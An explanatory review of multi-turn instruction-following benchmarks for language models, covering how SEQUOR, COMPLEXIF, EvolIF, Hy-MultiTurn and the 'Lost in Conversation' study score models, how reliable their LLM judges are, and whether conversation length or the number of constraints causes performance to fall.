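Stability is the share of fully correct turns in a conversation, averaged over all conversations. It partly repeats the first column, because every conversation that runs to completion ends with three failures. An eight-turn conversation therefore cannot score above 62.5%, while one of 20 turns can reach 85%. Recovery was poor even for the leader, GPT-5, which got the turn after a failure fully right only 29% of the time.

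A test with a fixed number of turns would have missed some of these differences. MiniMax-M2, an open-weight model, at first kept up with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but its performance dropped sharply after turn 10, and by turn 15 it was no better than the group behind it. A three-turn test could not have shown this. A fixed test also doesn't measure how long a model remains usable, which matters to someone planning to work with it for an hour.

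Endurance on EvolIF still depends on more than memory. One group of constraints requires a keyword to appear an exact number of times. GPT-5 satisfied these 90.67% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 80.60% and MiniMax-M2 66.92%, while the other seven models scored between 9% and 30%. The top three models on these constraints also last longest. Since a constraint can stay in force over several turns, a model that can't count keywords may fail three times in a row, which ends the conversation, even if it hasn't forgotten anything.

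Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a patience of three for practical reasons. They also counted how many turns each model got right before the user quit, with partial credit for turns where it met only some of the constraints. On this count, GPT-5 leads Llama 4 Maverick by 5.01 turns when the user quits at the first failure and by 11.90 with a patience of three. They conclude that patience widens the differences between models, but the relative difference does not grow. GPT-5's total is about three and a half times Llama's in the first case and slightly less in the second.

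### Fixed history or own history

EvolIF and Multi-IF both let each model continue from its own replies. So do Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, a benchmark of 50-turn conversations with constraints taken from real chats, where accuracy falls as the conversation gets longer. Other benchmarks prewrite the earlier replies, and one does both:

| Earlier replies | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
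| Fixed history | MT-Bench-101, StructFlowBench, MultiChallenge, COMPLEXIF, Hy-MultiTurn (object localisation and reference resolution) |
| Own history | MT-Bench, Multi-IF, EvolIF, SEQUOR, Hy-MultiTurn (the other four categories) |

With a fixed history, every model gets the same input, so a difference in scores can only come from the final reply. Each model also has to generate far fewer replies. The program-checked part of COMPLEXIF needs one reply for each of its 1,245 tasks, whereas SEQUOR needs 70,000 replies from every model for its 1,400 conversations.

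Testing a model on a conversation that contains its own earlier replies is closer to what a user experiences, because errors can build up. By the tenth turn, however, two models are no longer being tested on the same conversation. One may be continuing from nine good replies and the other from a string of mistakes, so each score reflects both how well the model handles the current message and how well it handled earlier ones.

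The choice can change which model looks weak. On the Hy-MultiTurn tasks with changing prices, Gemini 3.1 Pro continued from its own replies, and Ye and colleagues found that those replies kept outdated values in the conversation, where they conflicted with the user's later corrections. In a separate experiment, keeping only the user's messages in the history reduced this kind of error. But the assistant's replies helped on tasks about a fact mentioned in passing, perhaps because they repeat the fact, as when a reply to a remark about cat hair mentions the cat again. Changing the history made little difference on tasks where the model should withhold an action.

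A fixed history can hide a small model's decline over a conversation, as it did for ChatGLM3-6B on two MT-Bench-101 tasks. In the program-checked part of COMPLEXIF, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies. A 4B model's score there shows whether it can use a good history written by much stronger models, but doesn't reflect the mistakes it would have made in earlier turns.

Neither design includes a user who complains. The users in Multi-IF and SEQUOR send prepared messages whatever the model writes, and the EvolIF user can only end the conversation. The manager of the flats would probably have written back "three paragraphs, please", and many models might then have fixed the email. For COMPLEXIF, Xu and colleagues had the simulated user respond to the assistant's messages, but only while building the conversations. The model under test receives those exchanges as a finished record.

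### Strict scoring and partial credit

The task-level pass rate is the strict measure, and Xu and colleagues write its rule as a product. If a task has *k* constraints and the check *v*ⱼ is 1 when constraint *j* is met and 0 when it is broken, then

pass = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₖ.

A single zero makes the product zero, so a reply that meets 19 of its 20 constraints (95%) still fails the task.

The task-level and constraint-level pass rates can also lead to different comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer ten tasks, and each task has ten constraints. The first model breaks one constraint in every task. The second breaks five constraints in each of two tasks and none in the other eight. Both meet 90 of the 100 constraints, but the first passes no tasks and the second passes eight.

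Real models show milder versions of this. In COMPLEXIF's rubric-based part, models met 90.6% of the criteria on average but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks. With about seven criteria per task, they would pass about half the tasks if misses were independent of one another (0.906⁷ ≈ 0.50). The actual average pass rate was higher, at 64.5%, partly because the number of criteria varies between tasks and probably also because misses cluster in the difficult ones.

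In the Hy-MultiTurn results of Ye and colleagues, the ranking of some pairs of models depends on the measure. Tencent's Hy3, in its thinking mode, scores higher than ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro on weighted credit (67.2% against 62.9%), but Doubao gets slightly more replies entirely right (25.5% against 24.4%).

Most people would also fall short of a perfect score. *MMMT-IF* (2024), a benchmark of conversations about images, scores each reply by the share of the instructions given so far that it follows. The human raters who wrote its reference answers followed 94% of the instructions on average. If their misses were independent, they would follow all five instructions in a five-instruction conversation only about 73% of the time.

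### How reliable are LLM judges?

Xu and colleagues tested how much the choice of LLM judge matters by having Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B grade the same saved replies from 14 models. A model's highest and lowest scores differed by 7.1 points on average and by at most 8.7. Claude was usually the most lenient judge, with an average pass rate of 68.1%, and GPT-5.5 the strictest, with 61.2%.

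The judges agreed with one another on 92.7% to 94.5% of the criteria they graded, which sounds reassuring. But about 90% of criteria pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For Claude and GPT-5.5 this is (0.945 − 0.85) / 0.15, or about 0.63. The three pairs of judges ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, which is only moderate.

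Even so, the judges ranked the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. Disagreements on single criteria largely average out over thousands of criteria, and a strict judge is strict with every model. Still, among 14 models, a correlation of 0.97 is about what you would get if six pairs of neighbours in the ranking swapped places.

In one such change, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6, also made by Anthropic, above both Gemini models, while the other two judges ranked it below both. Opus also wrote the tasks and the earlier replies in this part of the benchmark, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of up to eight attempts by Opus met every criterion. All three judges ranked Opus first, but its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 6.0 points when it was the judge and 1.6 when GPT-5.5 was. The set-up probably favours Opus, and the 1.6-point lead is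 small enough that this may have decided first place. GPT-OSS 120B, which was also both judge and contestant, scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other judges did, but it scored two unrelated weak models higher by just as much.

Other benchmarks have checked their judges in different ways:

| Benchmark | Judge | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPLEXIF | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B | Each other | κ of 0.53 to 0.64 |
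| Hy-MultiTurn | GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Each other | κ of 0.835 |
| SEQUOR | GPT-OSS 120B | Replies written to meet or break a constraint | 93.55% correct |
| MultiChallenge (revised) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human raters | Agreement up by more than 5 points |

The judges in Hy-MultiTurn had a raw agreement of 94.1%, about the same as those in COMPLEXIF. Their kappa was much higher, at 0.835, mostly because passes and failures were much more evenly balanced in Hy-MultiTurn. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 64%. Changing the judge also had a similar effect in both benchmarks. Ye and colleagues found differences of up to 8.7 points for a single model, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. They also tested whether judges favoured models from their own family and found an advantage of only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance.

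Judges that agree with each other could still share the same mistakes. To address this in the SEQUOR check, Canaverde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash write pairs of replies, one meant to meet a constraint and the other to break it. GPT-OSS 120B recognised 98.8% of the violations but accepted only 88.3% of the compliant replies, so its errors are mostly false alarms. The true acceptance rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers inspected only some of the replies by hand, and a few "compliant" ones may have broken the constraint.

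These false alarms matter more when several constraints apply at once, because SEQUOR counts a turn as successful only if the reply meets every active constraint. If the judge wrongly marks a met constraint as failed 11.7% of the time, a perfect reply to a turn with three constraints passes only 69% of the time (0.883³). A model that scores 60% on such turns may therefore be fairly good.

A steady error rate could not create a decline over the conversation, though. With one constraint, a true fall from 90% to 70% would appear as a fall from about 80% to 62%, which is slightly smaller. This assumes that the judge is as accurate at turn 50 as at turn 1, which the check did not test because it used single-turn replies. Canaverde and colleagues also reduced the scope for error beforehand by removing constraints on which three judges often disagreed, such as a request for a "creative" response.

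Gupta and Siegel compare MultiChallenge's automatic verdicts with those of human raters, which is the most important check on the scores. They report that switching the judge to Gemini 2.5 Pro brought the two more than 5 points closer. Part of any change between the old leaderboard and the new one may therefore come from the change of judge. A Google model also led the revised ranking under this Google judge, although the yes/no rubric for each conversation leaves less room for favouritism than an open-ended grade would.

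### How small is too small a difference?

Even a perfect judge leaves some uncertainty, because a benchmark is only a sample of possible conversations. If a model passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. For a model that passes 65% of MultiChallenge's 273 conversations, the margin is almost 6 points either way. In the March 2026 ranking, the top three models were within 2.5 points of each other, a difference of about seven conversations. The order of those three tells us very little.

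Comparing models task by task is more sensitive because both models face the same easy and hard tasks. With this method, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 (77.2% and 75.8%), or between Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6 (74.2% and 71.6%). But Grok 4.5's 1.6-point lead over Kimi K3 was significant, even though it was smaller than Kimi K3's lead over Claude Opus 4.6. Significance depends on how consistently one model beats the other across tasks, so no single score gap works as a threshold for every pair.

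Details of the set-up can matter more than any of this. When Jia and colleagues removed the general instructions they normally place before each EvolIF conversation, Gemini 3 Pro's stability fell by 9 points on a sample of 50 conversations, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose by 2. For comparison, GPT-5 leads Gemini by less than 6 points in the full test. DeepSeek-V3.2's stability ranged from 38% to 48% depending on which language model had worded the user's messages. The broad ranking changed less. When only 30 of the 150 conversations were used, the same three models led, and only models with similar scores changed places.

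A gap of two or three points should usually count as a tie, and scores from different judges should not be compared. Larger gaps are more reliable, but their size can still depend on the judge. In the rubric part of COMPLEXIF, Qwen3.5 27B beat Qwen3.5 4B under all three judges Xu and colleagues used, but the margin was 12.3 points under Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.1 under GPT-OSS 120B.

Sampling error makes it hard to tell whether small models lose more in conversation than large ones. The multi-turn gap is a model's single-turn score minus its multi-turn score, so comparing two models' gaps involves four scores, each with its own error. If the errors were independent and the models passed about half the tasks, the margin of error on the difference between the gaps would be about 12 points with 273 tasks and between 5 and 6 with 1,245. Using the same tasks for all four scores reduces the margin,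 but a small model that seems to lose three points more than a large one may not actually lose more.

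## Is the difficulty the length of the conversation or the number of constraints?

Two benchmarks point to different causes, but their results conflict less than they seem to. In SEQUOR (May 2026), models follow even a single constraint less and less reliably over 50 turns. In COMPLEXIF (November 2026), ten-turn conversations are no harder than four-turn ones, but scores fall when a reply has to meet several constraints at once. COMPLEXIF's conversations are too short to show a decline as slow as SEQUOR's, and in both benchmarks extra constraints lower the score largely because each one is another chance to fail.

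### Fifty turns in SEQUOR

Canaverde and colleagues took their 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "Include grammar mistakes", from a collection of a million chatbot conversations recorded in 2023. They kept a constraint only if it suited most tasks and if models usually broke it when nobody had asked for it, so a model that overlooks one will usually fail the check.

The user's messages come from 200 invented people going about their day. Each person asks 50 questions, and no question depends on an earlier answer. Canaverde and colleagues ran the same questions under seven schedules of constraints, which makes 1,400 conversations. This table shows how far accuracy fell between turn 1 and turn 50 under five of the schedules, in percentage points:

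| Schedule | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One constraint from turn 1 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Three constraints from turn 1 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| One constraint, replaced every 10 turns | 22.7 | 11.5 |
| One constraint, then a second at turn 11 and a third at turn 21 | 65.4 | 40.0 |
| Up to three, added or replaced at random | 27.2 | 9.0 |

These losses are differences in percentage points, although the paper writes them with a percent sign. Nearly all the figures for individual models are multiples of 0.5, as expected when subtracting one percentage of 200 conversations from another. The abstract gives much smaller losses of 11%, 40% and 9%, which roughly match those of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall. In the main text, the average loss for constraints added over time is 63 points, probably because that figure also covers a schedule that adds one every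 five turns.

The averages hide a wide spread. With one constraint, GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5 points and Gemma 3 4B lost 54.5.

Some models may no longer have had the constraint in their input. When a conversation exceeded the context window, the software dropped the oldest part, which contained the constraint. GPT-OSS 120B was the most likely to be affected, since its one-constraint conversations averaged 95,000 tokens and varied a lot in length. But most of the decline must have another cause. Llama 3.3 70B lost 30 points in conversations that averaged only 28,000 tokens. Under the random schedule, accuracy fell by 27 points on average even though every active constraint was at most 15 turns old.

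### Four to ten turns in COMPLEXIF

Xu and colleagues designed COMPLEXIF to set conversation length and the number of constraints separately. For the part checked by programs, they had a language model reduce requests from older benchmarks to the bare task, such as writing a poem. They then drew one to three constraints for each task from IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval. A simulated user planned four to ten messages that asked only for content, and a model worked the constraints into them. The first constraint is always in the opening message, and any others come later.

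GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 then played the assistant, while the simulated user adapted its messages to the replies. Randomly drawn constraints can clash with the topic or be too hard for any model, so the same model got up to eight attempts at the final reply. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if at least one attempt met every constraint. From the 2,243 tasks that passed, they selected 1,245 with a more even mix of lengths and constraints.

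In one task, the user asks for a poem about nature and love in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. At turn 3, the user adds that each new sentence must begin with the last word of the previous one. The final message asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the rule from turn 1 and almost followed the one from turn 3, but it ended one sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light". The program failed the reply, although Claude had clearly not forgotten the rule.

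Conversation length made no detectable difference. Each of the seven lengths has 177 or 178 tasks, and the share of models that solved a task rose by 0.53 points per extra turn, with a standard error of 0.46, which is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 points per turn to a gain of 1.4. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as constraints stated just before the final reply. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the first constraint's distance from the final reply equals the conversation length, but they found no consistent decline with distance for later constraints either.

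The solvability filter may hide part of a length effect. If a long conversation made a task so hard that the strong model failed all eight attempts, the filter removed that task. The filter can't hide much of the effect, though, since one success in eight attempts was enough to keep a task.

A loss could also occur before the fourth turn, where COMPLEXIF has no data. Seven of the open-weight models passed an average of 39% of prompts on IFBench, a single-turn test, but averaged 30% on COMPLEXIF tasks with only one constraint. The two tests differ in topics and mix of constraints, so this gap is only weak evidence of a loss in the first few turns.

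### What an extra constraint costs

The number of constraints had a large effect. These are averages over the 14 models on the program-checked tasks:

| Constraints in the task | Tasks | Constraint-level pass rate | Task-level pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 573 | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 457 | 40.1% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 215 | 37.6% | 12.5% |

The task-level pass rate fell by almost two thirds when the number of constraints rose from one to three, although models met individual constraints about as often. The relative loss was similar for strong and weak models. With three constraints, the Claude and open-weight models each kept about a third of their one-constraint scores, and the two Gemini models kept about half.

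A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how much of this comes from multiplying probabilities. Models met 37.5% of the individual constraints across all tasks. If meeting one constraint were independent of meeting another, they would pass about 14% of the two-constraint tasks (0.375²) and 5% of the three-constraint tasks (0.375³). They actually passed 20.5% and 12.5%, so successes tend to occur together.

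Part of that difference comes from averaging strong and weak models. Xu and colleagues avoided this by making the prediction separately for each model. All 14 models still did better than they would if they met each constraint independently, by an average of 3.0 points with two constraints and 6.0 with three. They attribute this to some tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. Among 1,168 tasks that nearly all the models answered, no model solved 421, and every model solved 46.

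Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce the whole pattern. Suppose that models meet each constraint 63% of the time in half of the tasks and 11% of the time in the other half. The average is still 37%. Models would then pass (0.63² + 0.11²)/2 ≈ 20% of tasks with two constraints and (0.63³ + 0.11³)/2 ≈ 13% of those with three, very close to the real results. In this example the constraints don't interfere with each other, and adding one lowers the pass rate only because the model has one more constraint it can fail to meet.

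A single-message test by Harada and colleagues gives better evidence that constraints interfere with each other as more are added. It kept the task the same, whereas COMPLEXIF uses different tasks for each number of constraints. Some constraint types appear only in COMPLEXIF's one-constraint tasks because they can't be combined with others, which may be why models met single constraints less often than constraints in pairs. Harada and colleagues found that individual constraints were harder to meet when the others were present. They tried to predict the share of replies that met all ten constraints by multiplying the success rates for each one. The prediction was off by 34 points on average when they measured the rates one constraint at a time, but by only 2 points when they measured each rate with the other nine constraints present.

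Their test on programming tasks has a more extreme example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit in 97% of programs when that was the only style rule, but in only 2% when there were five other rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. The interference may be too small to notice with two or three constraints, but a long conversation can easily accumulate ten constraints.

### Length and number of constraints multiply

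Length and the number of constraints affect different parts of the same calculation. If *p*(*t*) is the chance that a reply at turn *t* meets a given constraint, and *k* independent constraints are in force, then

task-level pass rate at turn *t* = *p*(*t*)ᵏ.

A longer conversation can lower *p*, and an extra constraint raises *k*. This predicts SEQUOR's averages quite well. Accuracy with one constraint fell by 26 points on average. If it started between 80% and 90%, accuracy on three such constraints together would fall by 36 to 47 points. The actual drop was 38 points.

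Models lose much more when constraints arrive over time, for a similar reason. Those conversations start with one constraint and end with three, so their first turn is easier than their last. Under the same assumptions, going from one constraint at turn 1 to three at turn 50 would produce a loss of about 64 points, and the measured loss was 65. Most of the difference between the 38-point and 65-point losses therefore comes from the easier start.

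Canaverde and colleagues nevertheless conclude that constraints are harder to follow when they accumulate, and they support this with a fairer comparison. Average accuracy after the third constraint arrived was lower than in conversations that started with all three, even though the same number of constraints applied. They suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier constraints or combining them with the new one. The model's earlier replies may also contribute. When the third constraint arrives at turn 21, the input already contains 20 replies written without it, and a model that imitates them will tend not to follow it.

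### Why do the two benchmarks disagree about length?

The simplest explanation is that ten turns are too few to reveal a decline. If SEQUOR's average accuracy with one constraint starts at about 85%, as assumed earlier, a fall of 26 points over 49 turns is a loss of 31% of the starting level, or about 4% over six turns at an even pace. On COMPLEXIF, where models solve about 26% of tasks, a 4% relative loss is about one point. The margin of error there allows a loss of up to two points between turns 4 and 10, so a decline as gradual as SEQUOR's could go undetected.

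A third benchmark covers both ranges, though with far fewer conversations. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one lasting constraint, followed it with related requests that never repeated it, and tested the models at five points. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no trend in between. They then tested six of the models over 50 turns, using only constraints on numbers, format or logical rules. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. Each of these figures comes from just 72 replies, so the margin of error on the difference between turn 12 and turn 50 is about nine points either way. The results are therefore consistent with no decline, or with one larger than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's loss in SEQUOR.

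The second test also left out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was by far the weakest model in the first. It averaged 62.4% there, and its score fell by ten points between turns 3 and 12. The same model ranked first on COMPLEXIF's program-checked tasks, which suggests that one benchmark is not enough to judge how well a model handles conversation in general.

Another likely cause is who wrote the earlier replies. SEQUOR uses each model's own history, so a model that breaks a constraint at turn 8 has that reply in its context at every later turn. COMPLEXIF uses a fixed history, and in its poem task all three earlier poems follow every rule stated so far. The model therefore has a correct draft to revise and several examples to copy, while every SEQUOR question needs a new answer.

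Results from two other benchmarks support this explanation. In the MT-Bench-101 experiment, ChatGLM3-6B improved with prewritten replies and got worse with its own, though on only two tasks. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 452 spoken conversations of three to eight turns with a fixed history. The number of turns made no meaningful difference to the pass rate. Instruction retention scores held steady or improved when the user had spoken for longer. Gosai and colleagues think this is partly because the earlier replies already follow the user's instructions and so serve as examples.

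Even with a clean history, models in the same test became worse at staying consistent with their earlier replies as the recordings got longer. They passed 33.3% of the consistency tasks when the user had spoken for less than a minute and 20.0% when the user had spoken for three to five minutes.

The type of constraint may matter too. Many COMPLEXIF constraints, such as putting a keyword at an exact position in a sentence, are hard to meet even when the model doesn't overlook them. If a model starts to overlook constraints in one reply out of ten, its success rate on an easy constraint falls from 90% to 81%. On a constraint that it meets only 37% of the time, the rate falls to 33%, which is much harder to detect. A model can meet many of SEQUOR's constraints, such as answering in Russian or ending with "Thank you for asking", as long as it remembers them. COMPLEXIF's rubric-based part includes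 constraints on tone and persona, but Xu and colleagues measured the effect of length only on the program-checked part, so it is still an open question whether models stop following a tone sooner than a format.

SEQUOR scores every turn and COMPLEXIF scores only the last, but this explains almost none of the difference between their results. SEQUOR's losses are the drop in score from turn 1 to turn 50, so grading the 48 turns in between does not affect them.

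The difference in range is enough to reconcile the two results, and the difference in history probably contributes. Neither study tested these explanations directly.

### What happens when a constraint is replaced

SEQUOR's replacement schedule gives more evidence about the effect of length. Every ten turns, the user replaces the old constraint with a message such as "Forget prior constraints. From here on, the only rule is [new rule]". Average accuracy jumps at turns 11, 21, 31 and 41, each time returning to about its level at turn 1.

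Models can therefore follow an instruction given after a long history. At turn 41, the input contains 40 earlier questions and answers, and models follow the new constraint about as well as they followed the first one with no history. Their performance seems to depend on how far back the instruction is, or on what has happened since it was given.

Distance from the instruction can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy often falls faster after a replacement than after turn 1. At turn 50, the current constraint is only nine turns old, yet average accuracy is 23 points below its level at turn 1. With a single constraint that never changes, accuracy falls 26 points over the full 50 turns. So the earlier part of the conversation does affect accuracy, but the effect appears a few turns after the new instruction. Models may drift back towards cancelled constraints because the history is full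 of replies that followed them. They may also lose track of which constraint is current.

COMPLEXIF would have shown a decline this fast. A loss of 23 points over nine turns, starting from 85%, would correspond to a drop of about five points between COMPLEXIF's four-turn and ten-turn tasks, well outside its margin of error. COMPLEXIF's conversations contain no cancelled constraints and few bad replies, which fits both of these reasons.

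Replacing a constraint also changes several things at once. The new constraint is close to the question, and the history contains no violations of it for the model to copy. The recovery therefore can't show whether distance or copied mistakes caused the earlier decline.

Repeating the same constraint would be a cleaner test, because it shortens the distance and leaves the old mistakes in place. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on training models to show a chosen trait in their replies, includes such a test, with ten-turn conversations that name the trait either once or in every message. One of the trained models lost the trait from turn 2 onwards when only the first message named it. Half of its training requests had come after one to four unrelated turns, so practice with longer inputs was not enough to prevent the loss.

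An experiment to separate the explanations could use SEQUOR's questions with one constraint and keep every conversation at 50 turns. The constraint would appear at turn 1, 25 or 45 to vary its distance from the final reply. Each model would run with three histories of similar length: its own replies, prewritten replies that all follow the constraint, and prewritten replies that start to break it halfway through. If accuracy at turn 50 fell with distance even when every earlier reply followed the constraint, distance itself would be a cause. If it fell only when the history contained violations, the models would be copying mistakes. Running the same conversations with three constraints would show whether accuracy on each constraint falls further when there are more of them, or whether the pass rate falls only because there are more ways to fail.

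## How can a loss caused by conversation be told apart from general weakness?

Suppose two models each pass 40% of the tasks in a multi-turn benchmark. When the same tasks are given in single messages, the first model passes 80% and the second 45%. The first model loses half its score in conversation, while the second was already weak and loses little. A low multi-turn score alone is therefore not evidence of poor memory.

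The single-turn results in this example are the control. A good control uses the same information, constraints and scoring as the multi-turn version, and differs only in the conversation. A model's IFEval score is a poor control for the third turn of Multi-IF, where more constraints apply. A better control would put the constraints from all three turns into one message. Kwan and colleagues used an early paired design of this kind in MT-Eval.

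With a control, the loss can be expressed as the multi-turn gap in points or as a share of the single-turn score:

relative loss = multi-turn gap / single-turn score

The first model in the example has a gap of 40 points and a relative loss of 50%, compared with 5 points and 11% for the second. The relative loss is fairer to weak models, which have fewer points to lose. But it is unstable when the single-turn score is very low, since a drop from 4% to 2% also counts as a 50% loss.

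### One task in three forms

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks in three forms. The paper first appeared in May 2025 and won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

One of their tasks is a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? The answer is five hours, because he gains only 12 an hour. The three forms are:

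| Form | Name in the paper | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | FULL | The original problem in one message |
| List | CONCAT | The problem cut into reworded fragments, all in one message |
| Piecemeal | SHARDED | The same fragments, at most one per turn |

In the piecemeal form, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that some melt. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, plays the user. It has all the fragments and picks the one that best fits the conversation, so it can answer if the model under test asks how many snowballs Jay needs. Nobody tells the model under test that more information is coming.

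Laban and colleagues used a language model to split the original problems into fragments and reword them. They then tested each problem ten times in its whole form, as a list of fragments, and as a shuffled list. They kept a problem only if both lists reached at least 80% of the score for the whole form. They also edited the fragments by hand.

The scoring favours the piecemeal form. A program checks every answer the model gives, and the best one counts. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the fragments run out, so a model can have five tries at a problem with five fragments, but only one in the single-turn forms. The measured loss may therefore be smaller than the real loss.

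### How large the loss was

There were six tasks with 90 to 120 problems each, about 600 in total. Ten runs of each problem in each form, for each model, came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations, about a third of them multi-turn. These are averages over the models on a scale of 0 to 100, calculated from the paper's results for each model:

| Task | Whole | List | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
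| Write a Python function | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Write a database query | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Call software tools | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Solve a maths problem | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Describe a table in a sentence | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summarise documents with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

Every model did worse on every task in the piecemeal form, except that Cohere's Command-A described tables about equally well in both forms (27.7 and 27.9). Averaged over the six tasks, scores fell from about 66 to 39, and the relative loss averaged 39%. The paper's introduction mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, which doesn't match these results.

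Models kept 95.1% of their score when they received the fragments all at once as a list, so rewording accounts for only two or three points of the 26-point drop. The effect is small partly because Laban and colleagues had already removed the problems that suffered most from rewording. Three of the weaker models kept only 86% to 92%, so for them the list is a fairer baseline than the original problem.

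Results for a single model on a single task are much less certain than the overall average, which comes from 15 models and about 600 problems. *Found in Conversation* (2026), a paper on training models to avoid this loss, notes that having about 100 problems per task limits the precision of any estimate.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same problem can go well in one run and badly in the next. Laban and colleagues used the ten runs to split the loss in two. For each problem, they defined

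aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

and then averaged over all problems. Aptitude is roughly how well a model does when things go well, and unreliability is the distance between its good and bad runs.

The 2025 version by Laban and colleagues includes an example with ten pass/fail problems. In single messages, a model always solves nine of them and never solves the tenth, so it has an average score of 90, an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 0. Its average in conversation could fall to 60 in three ways:

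| In conversation, the model | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves six problems and never the other four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Solves nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Always solves three, and solves five more in six runs out of ten | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper gives the last figure as 60, but by its own definition it is 50. The measured results are closest to this third case. From the whole form to the piecemeal form, average aptitude fell from 76.2 to 64.5 (15%), and unreliability rose from 23.5 to 49.9 (112%). Subtracting unreliability from aptitude gives the 10th percentile, which fell from 52.7 to 14.6. The bad runs therefore lost about 38 points, while the good runs lost about 12.

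Laban and colleagues describe this as a small loss of aptitude and a large loss of reliability, but their definitions favour that conclusion. On a pass/fail task, aptitude barely falls until the model fails nearly every run. In the second row of the example, the model fails more than three runs in ten on nine of the problems, yet its aptitude is as high as before. The average score, which is what a user who has only one conversation can expect, fell by about 40%.

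The split suggests that most models can carry information from one turn to the next, since they could still solve most of the problems some of the time when the information arrived in pieces. A model without this ability would fail in every run, and its aptitude would collapse.

Chance differences early in a conversation seem to have large effects later. When Laban and colleagues set randomness to its minimum, GPT-4o's unreliability fell to 2.8 when it received whole problems but stayed at about 30 when it received them in pieces. Models are not fully deterministic even at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

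### Do newer models still lose as much?

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the award committee discussed the models' age but considered the conclusions still relevant to current models. Later tests mostly support those conclusions.

Laban's team repeated the experiment in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller because the two averages apparently use different baselines. The 39% compares the piecemeal form with the whole form, while the 33%, as the article describes it, compares the piecemeal form with the list form. Measured against the list, the original loss would be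 about 36%.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses from an independent test on the four pass/fail tasks, with five runs per problem. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 91.1 to 48.5 (the paper gives the first average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1). DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasons in writing before it replies, fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

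Liu and colleagues suspected that a random order of fragments might confuse models, for example by changing a quantity before introducing it, so they also tested the fragments in a logical order. This made little difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6, compared with 50.4 on the same four tasks in the original test. It scored about 87 on whole problems in both tests.

### Forgetting, or answering too early?

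The main objection to the piecemeal form is that it tests more than recall. Suppose the user has told the model that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but hasn't yet mentioned the melting. A model that answers "three hours" has used everything it has been told. When the last fragment adds the melting, the model has to discard that answer and start again. If it adjusts the old answer badly, the problem counts as failed, although the model may not have lost any information from earlier turns.

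Early answers are associated with lower scores. On the Python and maths tasks, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 30.9 when the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because models may answer early more often on problems they understand less well. The stopping rule may also exaggerate the difference. A conversation ends when the model answers correctly, so a successful first attempt is always in the last turn, and it would count as late if the researchers measured progress by the conversation's actual length.

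Two further experiments make forgetting an unlikely main cause. In the first, Laban and colleagues split 31 complex problems into two to eight fragments. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 with only two fragments, when there was just one earlier message to remember.

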